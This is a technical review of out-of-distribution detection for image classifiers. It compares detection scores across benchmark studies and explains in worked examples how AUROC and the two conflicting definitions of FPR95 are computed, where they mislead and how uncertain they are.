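Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used measures based on the risk–coverage curve instead of AUROC. This curve shows how the error rate among accepted inputs changes as inputs are accepted in order of confidence. A good score puts the errors last. They tested whether the scores could pick out misclassified ID images, and then OOD images at three distances from the ID data. In each setting, they used statistical tests to find which scores were indistinguishable from the best one. The table lists the scores that they name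 as most often among the leaders.

| Task | VGG-13 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified ID images | GEN, MSP, learned confidence scores | GEN, MSP |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit | No single group |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

CTM compares an image's features with the average features of each class, fDBD measures how far those features are from the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide compares them with the features of individual training images. Kernel PCA reconstruction error is similar to Residual but allows for curved patterns in the features. pNML combines the class probabilities with statistics of the training features.

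GEN was thus one of the best scores for finding the classifier's mistakes on familiar classes, but not for detecting inputs from unfamiliar classes. This differs from the 2023 results, where it beat energy and maximum logit on most classifiers. The number of classes may partly explain the difference, since GEN can count at most nine runner-up classes on CIFAR-10 but uses 99 on ImageNet. The two studies also used different performance measures, networks and OOD data, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

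Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also projected each image's features onto the main directions of variation in the training data and then recomputed the logits. On ViT, this slightly improved GEN and other scores based on the logits or probabilities. The modified scores beat the unmodified versions in 66% to 88% of comparisons.

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors, including GEN, on ImageNet with 56 differently trained versions of ResNet-50. They ranked the detectors on each version and averaged the ranks, with 1 the best possible. SCALE, which adjusts feature values before computing energy, came first with an average rank of 5.15. GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers of the network, came second with 6.54. NNGuide, ASH and fDBD also did well. All five methods use information from inside the network. MSP was among the lower-ranked methods.

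In this study, GEN's performance declined negligibly on the versions with the highest ID accuracy, while SCALE and ReAct did much worse on them. A method with excellent results on a standard ResNet-50 may therefore be a worse choice than GEN for a network trained by a newer recipe. Among the less accurate networks, GEN's performance depended heavily on accuracy, as MSP's did, and was much weaker on the least accurate ones.

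Tuning may have helped GEN adapt to these different networks. Krumpl and colleagues tried seven values of γ and six of M on held-out data that included OOD images. The values of γ went up to 10, although the original paper defines the score for γ between 0 and 1. MSP and energy had nothing to tune. A developer without OOD examples would have to use the default settings, which might make GEN less stable.

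### Uncertainty is not the same as unfamiliarity

GEN's strong performance at finding misclassified ID images is relevant to Li and colleagues' objection that such scores measure doubt about the label rather than unfamiliarity. Krumpl and colleagues found evidence of this weakness by splitting the ID images according to whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. MSP's AUROC against OOD images was 90.72% with the correctly labelled ID images but 67.70% with the misclassified ones. GRAM's was almost 90% with either group. Doubt about the label therefore interferes with OOD detection, but some methods that use information from inside the network largely avoid the problem.

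Li and colleagues argue that using a classifier's features does not solve OOD detection in general. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate ID features from OOD features in four ImageNet models (two ResNets and two ViTs). The oracle was trained on labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have, but it still could not fully separate them on the harder OOD datasets.

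They interpret the oracle's remaining error as a limit that no method using the same features can overcome. This claim is too strong, because the oracle can only divide the feature space with a flat boundary. If the ID classes form clusters all around a group of OOD images, a flat boundary cannot separate the two groups, but a method that measures distance to the clusters might. The limit does hold where ID and OOD images have practically identical features, as many of the cats and dogs in section 1 did, and GEN would fail there too.

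A second experiment showed that useful information in the features can be hard to find. Li and colleagues used examples of the OOD data to choose how many of the main directions of variation Mahalanobis distance should use, which improved its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions differed between OOD datasets. On one ViT, the 32 directions that helped most with one set of new ImageNet-style classes made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so a developer who does not know what unfamiliar inputs to expect cannot make this choice reliably.

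Li and colleagues conclude from these results that classifiers trained only on ID data are the wrong tool for OOD detection, though they acknowledge that simple scores such as MSP remain highly competitive on benchmarks. Unfamiliar images often make a classifier uncertain, and when this happens the scores work well, even if they were meant to measure something else. Liu and colleagues found that GEN with ViT reached an AUROC of 98.63% on iNaturalist, and a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images let through only 5.83% of OOD images. With BiT on ImageNet-O, the AUROC was 66.09% and a threshold set the same way let through 97.30% of OOD images. Li and colleagues' objection explains why such failures occur, but only a test on relevant data can show how common they will be.

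## AUROC: how well a score ranks familiar above unfamiliar inputs

GEN's AUROC of 98.63% on iNaturalist means that a randomly chosen ID photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD photograph 98.63% of the time. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a graph of how a detector performs at every possible threshold. This area equals the share of ID-OOD pairs that the detector ranks correctly.

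### Building the ROC curve

Suppose a test set contains 20 ID inputs and 20 OOD inputs. Sorting them by confidence score gives each input a rank from 1 (lowest) to 40 (highest). The OOD inputs have ranks 1 to 18, 24 and 33, and the ID inputs have the rest. Most of the OOD inputs rank lowest, as they should, but two score higher than some ID inputs.

The detector flags every input that scores below the threshold. To draw the curve, start with a threshold below all 40 scores and raise it past one input at a time. The vertical axis shows recall, the share of OOD inputs flagged so far, and the horizontal axis shows the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. Passing an OOD input moves the curve up by 1/20, and passing an ID input moves it right by 1/20. The curve turns at these points:

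| Ranks flagged | ID inputs wrongly flagged | OOD inputs flagged (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1–18 | 0% | 90% |
| 1–23 | 25% | 90% |
| 1–24 | 25% | 95% |
| 1–32 | 65% | 95% |
| 1–33 | 65% | 100% |
| 1–40 | 100% | 100% |

The area under the curve consists of three rectangles:

0.25 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 1.00 = 0.955

A perfect detector's curve goes straight up to 100% recall before moving right, so the area under it is 1. Each point on the curve is the result at one threshold, such as a false rejection rate of 25% at 95% recall.

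### The area as a share of pairs

Each ID input contributes a vertical strip 1/20 wide. Its height is the share of OOD inputs that the detector has already flagged, which are those that score lower than this ID input. Every correctly ranked pair therefore adds 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400 to the area.

In this example, the 18 lowest OOD inputs each score below all 20 ID inputs, which makes 360 correct pairs. The OOD input at rank 24 scores below 15 ID inputs, and the one at rank 33 scores below 7. The total is 382 correct pairs out of 400, so the AUROC is 0.955.

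If an ID input and an OOD input have the same score, the threshold passes both at the same time and the curve moves diagonally. Half of the small square for that pair lies under the diagonal, so a tie counts as half a correct pair. Rounding can cause ties. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 rounds to exactly 1, so a very confident classifier can give many inputs the same MSP.

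Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this connection to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. They used 109 brain scans rated by a reader from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). With ties counted as one half, the abnormal scan had the higher rating in 89.3% of pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan, which was also the area under the curve when they joined its points with straight lines. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 91.1%, because a five-point scale hides some of the differences the reader could see.

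They also pointed out that the share of correct pairs is the Wilcoxon statistic, a standard way to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Software can therefore compute AUROC from ranks without comparing every pair:

AUROC = (R − n(n + 1)/2) / (n × m)

Here n is the number of ID inputs, m is the number of OOD inputs, and R is the sum of the ID ranks. In the example, R is 592, so the numerator is 592 − 210 = 382. The shortcut matters for large benchmarks such as the ImageNet test of Zhang and colleagues, where 45,000 ID images and the 49,000 images of one OOD dataset form about 2.2 billion pairs.

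### What changes AUROC and what does not

A score unrelated to whether an input is familiar has an expected AUROC of 0.5. So does a score that is the same for every input, because every pair is a tie. An AUROC below 0.5 means the score tends to rank pairs the wrong way round, and reversing its sign would change an AUROC of a to 1 − a. On iNaturalist, reversing GradNorm would raise its AUROC for Swin to 66.21% but lower it for BiT to 13.87%, so a developer would need to know in advance which classifiers need the reversal.

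Papers differ on whether they treat OOD or ID as the positive class. The choice doesn't affect AUROC if the score is reversed along with the labels, because the same pairs still count as correct. Swapping the labels alone would turn the 0.955 in the example into 0.045.

AUROC does not depend on the proportion of ID to OOD inputs either. With ten copies of every ID input, the example would have 3,820 correct pairs out of 4,000, and AUROC would still be 0.955. Researchers can therefore compare results from test sets with different proportions, but AUROC does not reflect how often OOD inputs occur in use. Hanley and McNeil considered it useful to measure how well a test can discriminate separately from the mix of patients and the consequences of each error.

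AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order, such as taking the logarithm of every MSP, leaves it unchanged. An ID input that scores above an OOD input counts the same whether the gap is small or large.

### Why temperature scaling can change the order

Temperature scaling looks like another order-preserving transformation, but it isn't one for MSP when there are three or more classes. The method, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes it, divides all logits by a single temperature T. To see what happens to MSP, let gₖ be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of each other class k. Then:

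MSP = 1 / (1 + Σₖ exp(−gₖ/T))

With two classes there is only one gap, and a larger gap means a higher MSP at every temperature. With more classes, the temperature changes how much each gap matters. At a very low T, the smallest gap dominates the sum, so MSP ranks inputs by that gap. At a very high T, exp(−gₖ/T) is approximately 1 − gₖ/T, so MSP ranks inputs by the total of their gaps.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with three classes:

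| Input | Logits | Gaps | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2, −3, −3 | 1 and 1 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.1 and 3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first input, which has the larger smallest gap, ranks higher at T = 1, but the second, which has the larger total, ranks higher at T = 3. In a four-class example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), temperatures of 0.3, 1 and 3 produce three different rankings of the same three images.

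*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* argues that such swaps are nevertheless rare, because the MSPs of two inputs are equal only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weak because a pair that crosses at one temperature stays in the new order at all higher temperatures unless it crosses again. The number of swaps therefore depends on how many pairs cross between the old temperature and the new one.

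Zhang and colleagues' benchmark results show that the number can be large. The table gives the AUROC they report for MSP, in percent, before and after temperature scaling.

| ID data | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, scaled MSP | Far-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, scaled MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 88.09 | 90.73 | 90.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 80.90 | 77.76 | 78.74 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.34 | 83.69 | 90.13 | 90.82 |
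| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.02 | 77.14 | 85.23 | 87.56 |

On far-OOD data for the full ImageNet, scaling raised AUROC by 2.33 points while ID accuracy stayed at 76.18%. Scaling must therefore have changed the order of at least 2.33% of the ID–OOD pairs, averaged over the three far-OOD datasets, and more if it also reversed some pairs that were already ranked correctly.

The gain probably arises because calibrating an overconfident classifier requires a temperature above 1, which gives distant classes more weight. MSP then ranks inputs more nearly by how far the largest logit is above the average logit. That is similar to the maximum logit score, which did even better on these data, at 89.57%. The explanation is incomplete, though, because on near-OOD data the scaled MSP beat the maximum logit, 77.14% to 76.46%.

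### The best possible score

The overlap between ID and OOD inputs limits how well any score can separate them. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the best possible score using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Let p_id(x) be the density of ID inputs at x, roughly how common inputs like x are among ID data, and let p_ood(x) be the same for OOD data. The best detector flags inputs where the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x) is high. No other score achieves a higher recall for the same share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, so the ratio gives the highest possible ROC curve and the largest area under it.

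An invented example shows why. Suppose images come in three kinds, and a detector can recognise the kind but nothing else:

| Kind of image | Share of ID images | Share of OOD images | OOD/ID ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clear object | 70% | 10% | 0.14 |
| Several objects | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Blurred outline | 10% | 60% | 6 |

Flagging the blurred outlines first catches 60% of the OOD images and wrongly flags only 10% of the ID images, the best trade-off of any kind of image. The images with several objects come next. This order gives an AUROC of 0.845, counting images of the same kind as ties, which is the highest of any order.

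Now suppose a classifier is most uncertain about images with several objects, because several labels could be correct, and somewhat less uncertain about blurred outlines. A detector based on its uncertainty would wrongly rank the images with several objects as less familiar than the blurred outlines, and its AUROC would be 0.755. Li and colleagues object to this weakness.

Paplhám and colleagues add that a classifier's uncertainty depends partly on how much it has left to learn. That part disappears as the training data grow, but the density ratio remains.

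They tested how much this matters with 14 methods for estimating uncertainty. For CIFAR-10, they used about 50 human labels per test image to estimate each prediction's avoidable error, which is how much worse it was than the best possible prediction. They ranked the methods by how well each identified predictions with a large avoidable error, and again by AUROC for OOD detection. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.18 for near-OOD data and 0.04 for far-OOD data, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On a dataset of faces labelled with apparent ages, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47. A high AUROC is thus poor evidence that a method can identify where the classifier could improve, although methods that are good at one task are sometimes good at the other.

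*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) notes that p_ood is difficult to obtain, which makes the density ratio hard to use directly. A developer who has OOD examples can train a second classifier to separate them from ID data. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that an ideal classifier of this kind would be optimal, but only for the OOD distribution its examples came from. Different OOD data have a different density ratio, so the best score for one test set may not be the best for another.

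Without OOD examples, a developer can estimate p_id alone and flag inputs with a low density. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that this gives the best AUROC if the OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the space in which the density is measured. The ratio's numerator is then constant, so the ratio depends only on p_id.

Real OOD images are rarely spread so evenly. For example, *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) ranked images by likelihood, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data. The 150 images ranked as most OOD were all from CIFAR-10.

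### Sampling error

A measured AUROC is an estimate from a finite test set, and another sample of images would give a somewhat different result. The 400 pairs in the forty-input example come from only 40 inputs, so one input can affect many of them. The OOD input at rank 33 alone causes 13 of the 18 wrong pairs. Without it, AUROC would be 375/380, or 0.987.

If the 400 pairs were independent, the standard error of the AUROC, which measures its typical sampling error, would be √(0.955 × 0.045 / 400) = 0.010. Hanley and McNeil give an approximation that takes the shared inputs into account. With θ for the AUROC, n for the number of ID inputs and m for the number of OOD inputs:

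SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n × m)

Q₁ is the chance that two random OOD inputs both score below the same ID input, and Q₂ is the chance that one OOD input scores below two ID inputs. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as θ/(2 − θ) and 2θ²/(1 + θ). In the example, the standard error is 0.035, more than three times the naive figure.

A method by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson estimates the error from the scores themselves:

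1. For each ID input, compute the share of OOD inputs below it. In the example, five ID inputs have a share of 0.90, eight have 0.95 and seven have 1.
2. For each OOD input, compute the share of ID inputs above it. Eighteen have a share of 1, one has 0.75 and one has 0.35.
3. Compute the variance of each list, divide it by the number of inputs in that list, and add the two results.
4. Take the square root.

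This also gives 0.035. More than 90% of the variance comes from the OOD list, because of its two misplaced inputs.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Here that would be 0.89 to 1.02, but AUROC cannot exceed 1. The bootstrap avoids this by drawing new test sets from the existing inputs, with replacement, and computing AUROC for each. *The Signal in the Noise* repeats this 10,000 times, keeping the ratio of ID to OOD inputs constant, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval. In the forty-input example, about 12% of draws would contain neither of the two misplaced OOD inputs and would have an AUROC of 1, so the interval would end at exactly 1.

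Both methods fail when the measured AUROC is exactly 1, because the DeLong variance is then zero and resampling cannot produce a wrongly ranked pair. *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, a study of a blood test for sepsis, instead uses the rule of three. If none of k independent trials fails, the failure rate is probably no higher than about 3/k. The study sets k to the number of pairs it can form without using anyone twice. With 20 ID and 20 OOD inputs, k is 20, so even a perfect result would only support an AUROC above about 0.85.

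Large benchmarks have much smaller standard errors. With 45,000 ID images, 5,879 OOD images and an AUROC of 76%, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The smaller group largely determines the precision, so adding ID images would hardly improve it.

Comparing two detectors on the same images is more precise than these separate errors suggest, because a hard image often lowers both AUROCs. The DeLong test accounts for this by estimating how the two AUROCs vary together. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) used it to compare OOD detectors, along with bootstrap intervals from 1,000 samples.

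*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that the DeLong method treats the trained model as fixed. Its interval accounts for variation from the choice of test inputs but not from retraining the network. Zhang and colleagues report the variation from retraining for their smaller datasets by training each network three times. On far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.43 points across the three runs, larger than the 0.24-point gain from temperature scaling. The gain could still be real, since both scores use the same networks, but establishing that would require comparing the scores within each run. The 1,000-class ImageNet has only one run, so the table contains no estimate of this variation for it.

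### Thresholds nobody would use

AUROC is also the average recall over all false rejection rates from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. In the forty-input example, 0.35 of the total area of 0.955 comes from thresholds that reject at least 65% of ID inputs. A food classifier that rejected two thirds of all food photographs would be useless, but recall at those thresholds still adds to its AUROC.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that one detector can have a higher AUROC than another while catching fewer OOD inputs at every false rejection rate below some limit. If a developer can only accept rates below that limit, the detector with the lower AUROC is the better choice.

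A partial AUROC measures the area under only the useful part of the curve. If the developer of the forty-input detector would never reject more than 25% of ID inputs, the relevant area is 0.225 out of a possible 0.25. This is an average recall of 90%, compared with 95.5% over the full curve. *pROC*, a software package for ROC analysis, computes confidence intervals for partial areas with the bootstrap and for full areas with DeLong's method. However, someone has to choose the limit, and results from studies that use different limits are hard to compare.

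## False rejection at 95% recall and its two definitions

FPR95 is a detector's false positive rate when its true positive rate is 95%. To calculate it, a researcher sets the threshold so that the detector calls 95% of the positive inputs positive (the true positive rate), then measures the share of negative inputs that it wrongly calls positive (the false positive rate). FPR95 describes the detector at a single point on its ROC curve instead of averaging over the whole curve.

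Papers disagree about which class is positive, so FPR95 can mean either of two error rates:

- If OOD is the positive class, it is false rejection at 95% recall, the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold flags 95% of OOD inputs.
- If ID is the positive class, it is missed detection at 95% acceptance, the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs.

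Lower is better under both definitions. AUROC is the same under both, so readers can't tell from a paper's AUROC figures which rate its FPR95 column contains.

### The formulas

Let F_id(s) and F_ood(s) be the shares of ID and OOD inputs that score below s. Let Q_ood(0.95) be the score that 95% of OOD inputs fall below, and Q_id(0.05) the score that 5% of ID inputs fall below. Then:

False rejection at 95% recall = F_id(Q_ood(0.95))

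Missed detection at 95% acceptance = 1 − F_ood(Q_id(0.05))

The threshold for false rejection comes from the OOD scores, so each OOD dataset has its own. The threshold for missed detection comes from the ID scores alone and is the same for every OOD dataset. A developer without OOD examples can therefore set only the threshold for missed detection.

In the forty-input example, the OOD inputs have ranks 1 to 18, 24 and 33. Detecting 19 of the 20 OOD inputs requires a threshold past rank 24, which also flags five of the 20 ID inputs, so false rejection at 95% recall is 25%, as on the ROC curve. If the threshold is instead set to accept 19 of the 20 ID inputs, it can reject only the one at rank 19. The detector then misses the OOD inputs at ranks 24 and 33, so missed detection is 2 out of 20, or 10%. A paper could report either figure as FPR95 for the same detector and data.

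The two rates differ most when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed and the ID average is 3 units above the OOD average. If the standard deviation is 2 for ID scores and 1 for OOD scores, false rejection is 25% and missed detection is 61%. Swapping the standard deviations swaps the two rates but leaves AUROC at 0.91.

If false rejection at 95% recall is at most 5%, missed detection at 95% acceptance is also at most 5%, because some threshold both flags at least 95% of OOD inputs and accepts at least 95% of ID inputs. The converse holds for the same reason. Above 5%, neither rate determines the other.

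### Dependence on a few inputs

If the OOD input at rank 24 moves to rank 32, the inputs at ranks 25 to 32 each move to the preceding rank. A threshold that flags 19 OOD inputs must now reach rank 32, so it also flags 13 ID inputs. The table compares the two rankings.

| Measure | OOD input at rank 24 | OOD input at rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection at 95% recall | 25% | 65% |
| Missed detection at 95% acceptance | 10% | 10% |
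| AUROC | 0.955 | 0.935 |

A single input has raised false rejection by 40 points. With 20 OOD inputs, the detector can miss one and still reach 95% recall, so the rate depends only on the position of the second most ID-like OOD input. The most ID-like one could move from rank 33 to rank 40 without changing the rate, and reordering the 18 OOD inputs at the bottom wouldn't change it either.

Missed detection has the same weakness at the other end of the ranking. If the two lowest ID inputs in the original example move from ranks 19 and 20 to ranks 1 and 2, the detector may reject only one of them, so it must accept everything from rank 2 upwards, including all 20 OOD inputs. Missed detection rises from 10% to 100%, while false rejection stays at 25% and AUROC falls to 0.865.

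Mislabelled images can have this effect on a real benchmark. The 1,207 overlapping Tiny ImageNet images that Yang and colleagues removed from their CIFAR-10 benchmark made up about 12% of a test set of 10,000. Suppose they had left these images in, and a detector separated real OOD images from CIFAR-10 images perfectly. The detector would flag the 88% that are real OOD images, but to reach 95% recall it would also have to flag mislabelled images amounting to another 7% of the test set. If the mislabelled images scored like ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the same threshold would reject about 59% of the ID test set. Missed detection would be only about 11%, and AUROC would be 94%.

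### How both definitions came into use

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUROC and AUPR, not FPR95. AUPR is the area under a curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of inputs called positive that are positive, so AUPR depends on which class is positive and how common it is. They therefore reported AUPR with each class as the positive one. In a test on newsgroup posts, MSP had an AUPR of 92% with familiar topics as the positive class and 45% with unfamiliar topics, largely because 84% of the posts were on familiar topics. AUROC was 75% in both cases.

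*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN and reported the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. It treated ID images as positive, so its false positive rate measures missed detection. For a DenseNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped Tiny ImageNet images, ODIN reduced this rate from MSP's 34.7% to 4.3%. Because 4.3% is below 5%, ODIN's false rejection at 95% recall must also have been below 5%. For MSP, we can infer only that false rejection was above 5%. The FPR95 results quoted earlier for the energy score and GEN use the same definition as ODIN's.

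In the 2022 version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues treated in-distribution (ID) data as the positive class, but in version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues treated OOD data as positive. As defined in the two papers, the two versions' FPR95 figures therefore measure different quantities, even on the same datasets.

Zhang and colleagues justify their choice by citing machine learning convention and Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper. The paper is weak support, because Hendrycks and Gimpel called ID examples positive and OOD examples negative when describing their image experiments, and otherwise reported results both ways. The appeal to convention is stronger, since in most detection problems, such as disease screening, the positive class is what the detector is meant to detect.

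Both definitions still appear in papers from 2026. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) use ODIN's definition in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*. They train networks so that correct and incorrect predictions have clearly different confidence. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data, this reduced missed detection from 30.5% under ordinary training to 16.3%.

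Huang, Duan and colleagues (2026) define FPR95 in *MorphSNN* as the share of ID samples wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD samples. Elsewhere, though, they set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID samples. We can tell from their results which definition they used.

### Working out which rate a paper reports

Huang and colleagues define FPR95 as a false rejection rate, but their published figures must be missed detection rates, calculated from errors on OOD recordings. They tested a network for recognising hand gestures on 288 ID recordings, so the smallest possible false rejection rate above zero is 1/288, or 0.35%. Yet they report an FPR95 of 0.33% for a nearest-neighbour detector on one OOD dataset. That dataset has 914 recordings, and 3/914 is 0.33%. The other four detectors' rates on it also equal whole numbers of 914ths after rounding. On another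 OOD dataset, with exactly 1,000 recordings, all five rates are whole numbers of thousandths.

This check only works on a small test set. The third OOD dataset has 4,975 recordings, so possible values are only 0.02 points apart and almost any percentage with two decimals would fit. For most large benchmarks, the reader has to rely on the paper's description of its measures or on its evaluation code.

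The most useful statement to look for is which class counts as positive when the paper defines its rates. Two other clues are unreliable:

- **The detector's output.** Liang and colleagues write a detector that outputs 1 for OOD images, but treat ID as positive when they measure it. Zhang and colleagues use 1 for ID in their formal definition of the task and 1 for OOD in their equation for the detector.
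- **The direction of the score.** scio, a software library, treats OOD as positive and expects OOD inputs to have low scores. pytorch-ood also treats OOD as positive but expects them to have high scores.

A paper's description of how the threshold was chosen can show which rate it reports. The rate is missed detection if the 95% threshold was set using ID data alone, and false rejection if each OOD dataset needed its own threshold to reach 95%.

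### What evaluation libraries compute

Software can make the confusion worse, because functions with nearly the same name return different rates:

- pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* labels OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is false rejection. The documentation refers readers to Liang and colleagues' paper for more information, although that paper defines the opposite rate.
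- detectors gives ID inputs the label 1 and OOD inputs the label 0, so its function returns missed detection.
- deel-ai's library labels OOD inputs as 1 by default and reports false rejection at 95% recall. Users can also request other combinations of rates. Asking for the false negative rate at a 5% false positive rate gives missed detection at 95% acceptance.
- PyPI's *OOD Detection Metrics* describes a package that leaves the choice of labels to the user.

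The last package's example for AUROC shows how much FPR95 depends on which class is labeled positive. The five scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3, and only the fourth input is positive. AUROC is 0.75. A threshold low enough to include the positive input also includes one of the four negatives, so FPR95 is 25%. If the user swaps the classes and reverses the scores, AUROC is still 0.75, but the threshold now has to include all four new positives. It then also includes the only negative, so FPR95 is 100%.

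probly has a function for the false negative rate at a chosen true positive rate, with 95% as the default. These two rates always add up to 100% when they refer to the same positive class and threshold. At a true positive rate of at least 95%, the false negative rate is at most 5% for any detector, good or bad. A user who wants either version of FPR95 needs the library's separate function for the false positive rate.

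With a finite test set, there may be no threshold where the true positive rate is exactly 95%. pytorch-ood and probly both use the first threshold where the rate is at least 95%. With fewer than 20 positive inputs, the detector must classify all of them correctly to reach that rate, so the result depends on the hardest positive input.

Tied scores can raise the true positive rate well above 95%. If more than 5% of OOD inputs have an MSP that rounds to exactly 1, the only way to reach 95% recall is to flag every input, so false rejection is 100%. Missed detection usually avoids this problem because its threshold lies among the lowest ID scores, where very confident predictions do not occur.

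For image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, pytorch-ood has a mode that computes FPR95 separately for each image and averages the results. Each image gets its own threshold, set using its correct labels, which a detector in use would not have. The average can be lower than the error rate at any single threshold applied to all images.

### Why 95%

Liang and colleagues define their measure without giving a reason for choosing 95%. Using the same rate lets papers compare results, but the choice of rate can have a large effect on those results. The table shows the original forty-input example at other required rates.

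| Required rate | False rejection at this recall | Missed detection at this acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 5% |
| 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 95% | 25% | 10% |
| 100% | 65% | 10% |

The detector rejects no ID inputs at 90% recall but a quarter of them at 95%. Someone who needs 99% recall cannot work out the false rejection rate at that level from the result at 95%. deel-ai's library accepts any whole percentage from 1 to 99, so reporting several values takes little extra work.

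The convention also affects how researchers tune their methods. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and the size of its image changes to minimise FPR95 on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset. They might have chosen different settings with another target.

Liang and colleagues also report a detection error, which is the average of the two error rates at the 95% threshold, assuming that ID and OOD inputs are equally common. It cannot fall below 2.5%, because the threshold rejects 5% of ID images even if the detector could separate the two groups perfectly. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues use "detection error" to mean the lowest average error at any threshold. They report 8.8% for a network with ordinary training, whereas Liang and colleagues' formula would give 17.8% for the same network.

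### Sampling error

A measured false rejection rate has two sources of error. The ID test set is a sample, so the share of ID inputs below a given threshold is uncertain. The threshold is uncertain too, because it comes from a sample of OOD inputs. For large test sets, the standard error is approximately:

SE² = f(1 − f)/n + r² × 0.95 × 0.05/m

Here f is the false rejection rate, n is the number of ID inputs and m is the number of OOD inputs. The ratio r is the density of ID scores near the threshold divided by the density of OOD scores there. If r is 3, moving the threshold to catch one more percentage point of the OOD inputs rejects about three more percentage points of the ID inputs. The ratio tends to be high because the threshold lies in the upper tail of the OOD scores, where there are few OOD scores and often many ID scores.

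If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread and AUROC is 0.955, false rejection is about 22% and r, the ratio of the two groups' score densities at the threshold, is 2.9. With 1,000 inputs in each group, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points for the false rejection rate and less than half a point for AUROC. Uncertainty in the threshold accounts for about 70% of the variance in the false rejection rate.

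Which rate is measured more precisely depends on the sizes of the test sets. The earlier ImageNet example has 45,000 ID images, 5,879 OOD images and an AUROC of 76%, and only about 294 of the OOD images lie above the threshold for 95% recall. With the same bell-shaped model, the standard error is about 0.9 points for false rejection and 0.7 points for missed detection. Missed detection is more precise here because its threshold is set on the ID images, the larger group.

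The approximation fails for the original forty-input example, where only two OOD inputs lie among the ID inputs, so resampling is more informative. Keeping the ID inputs fixed and drawing 20 OOD inputs with replacement gives a false rejection at 95% recall of 0% in about 39% of draws, 25% in 34% and 65% in 26%. A published figure of 25% from such a small test would therefore be very unreliable.

For missed detection, the threshold is set on the ID inputs, so a small ID test set is the main concern. Huang and colleagues use 288 ID recordings, and a threshold that accepts 95% of them rejects only 14. On new recordings of the same kind, that threshold's true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 92.5% to 97.5%. On one dataset, they report missed detection of 1.90% for their own detector and 2.70% for the nearest-neighbour detector, a difference of 8 recordings out of 1,000. Another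 sample of ID recordings could move both thresholds and might change which detector has the lower rate.

A bootstrap can account for both sources of error if it resamples the ID and OOD inputs and recomputes the threshold for each resample. Keeping the original threshold would leave out the error in the threshold, which is often the larger of the two.

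## Why AUROC and false rejection can rank methods differently

AUROC averages a detector's recall over every false rejection rate from 0% to 100%, while FPR95 is the false rejection rate at a single threshold, the one that gives 95% recall. If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, it does better on both measures. If the curves cross, each detector is better over part of the range, and the two measures can rank them differently.

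AUROC and false rejection at 95% recall constrain each other only loosely. Suppose a detector's false rejection rate at 95% recall is f. An ROC curve never falls, so recall is at most 95% to the left of f and at least 95% to the right. AUROC therefore lies between 0.95(1 − f) and 1 − 0.05f. If f is 50%, AUROC can be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%. If f is 5%, the range narrows to between 90.25% and 99.75%, so strong detectors leave much less room for disagreement between the measures than weak ones. The same limits apply if f is the missed detection rate at 95% acceptance.

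### Two detectors with bell-shaped scores

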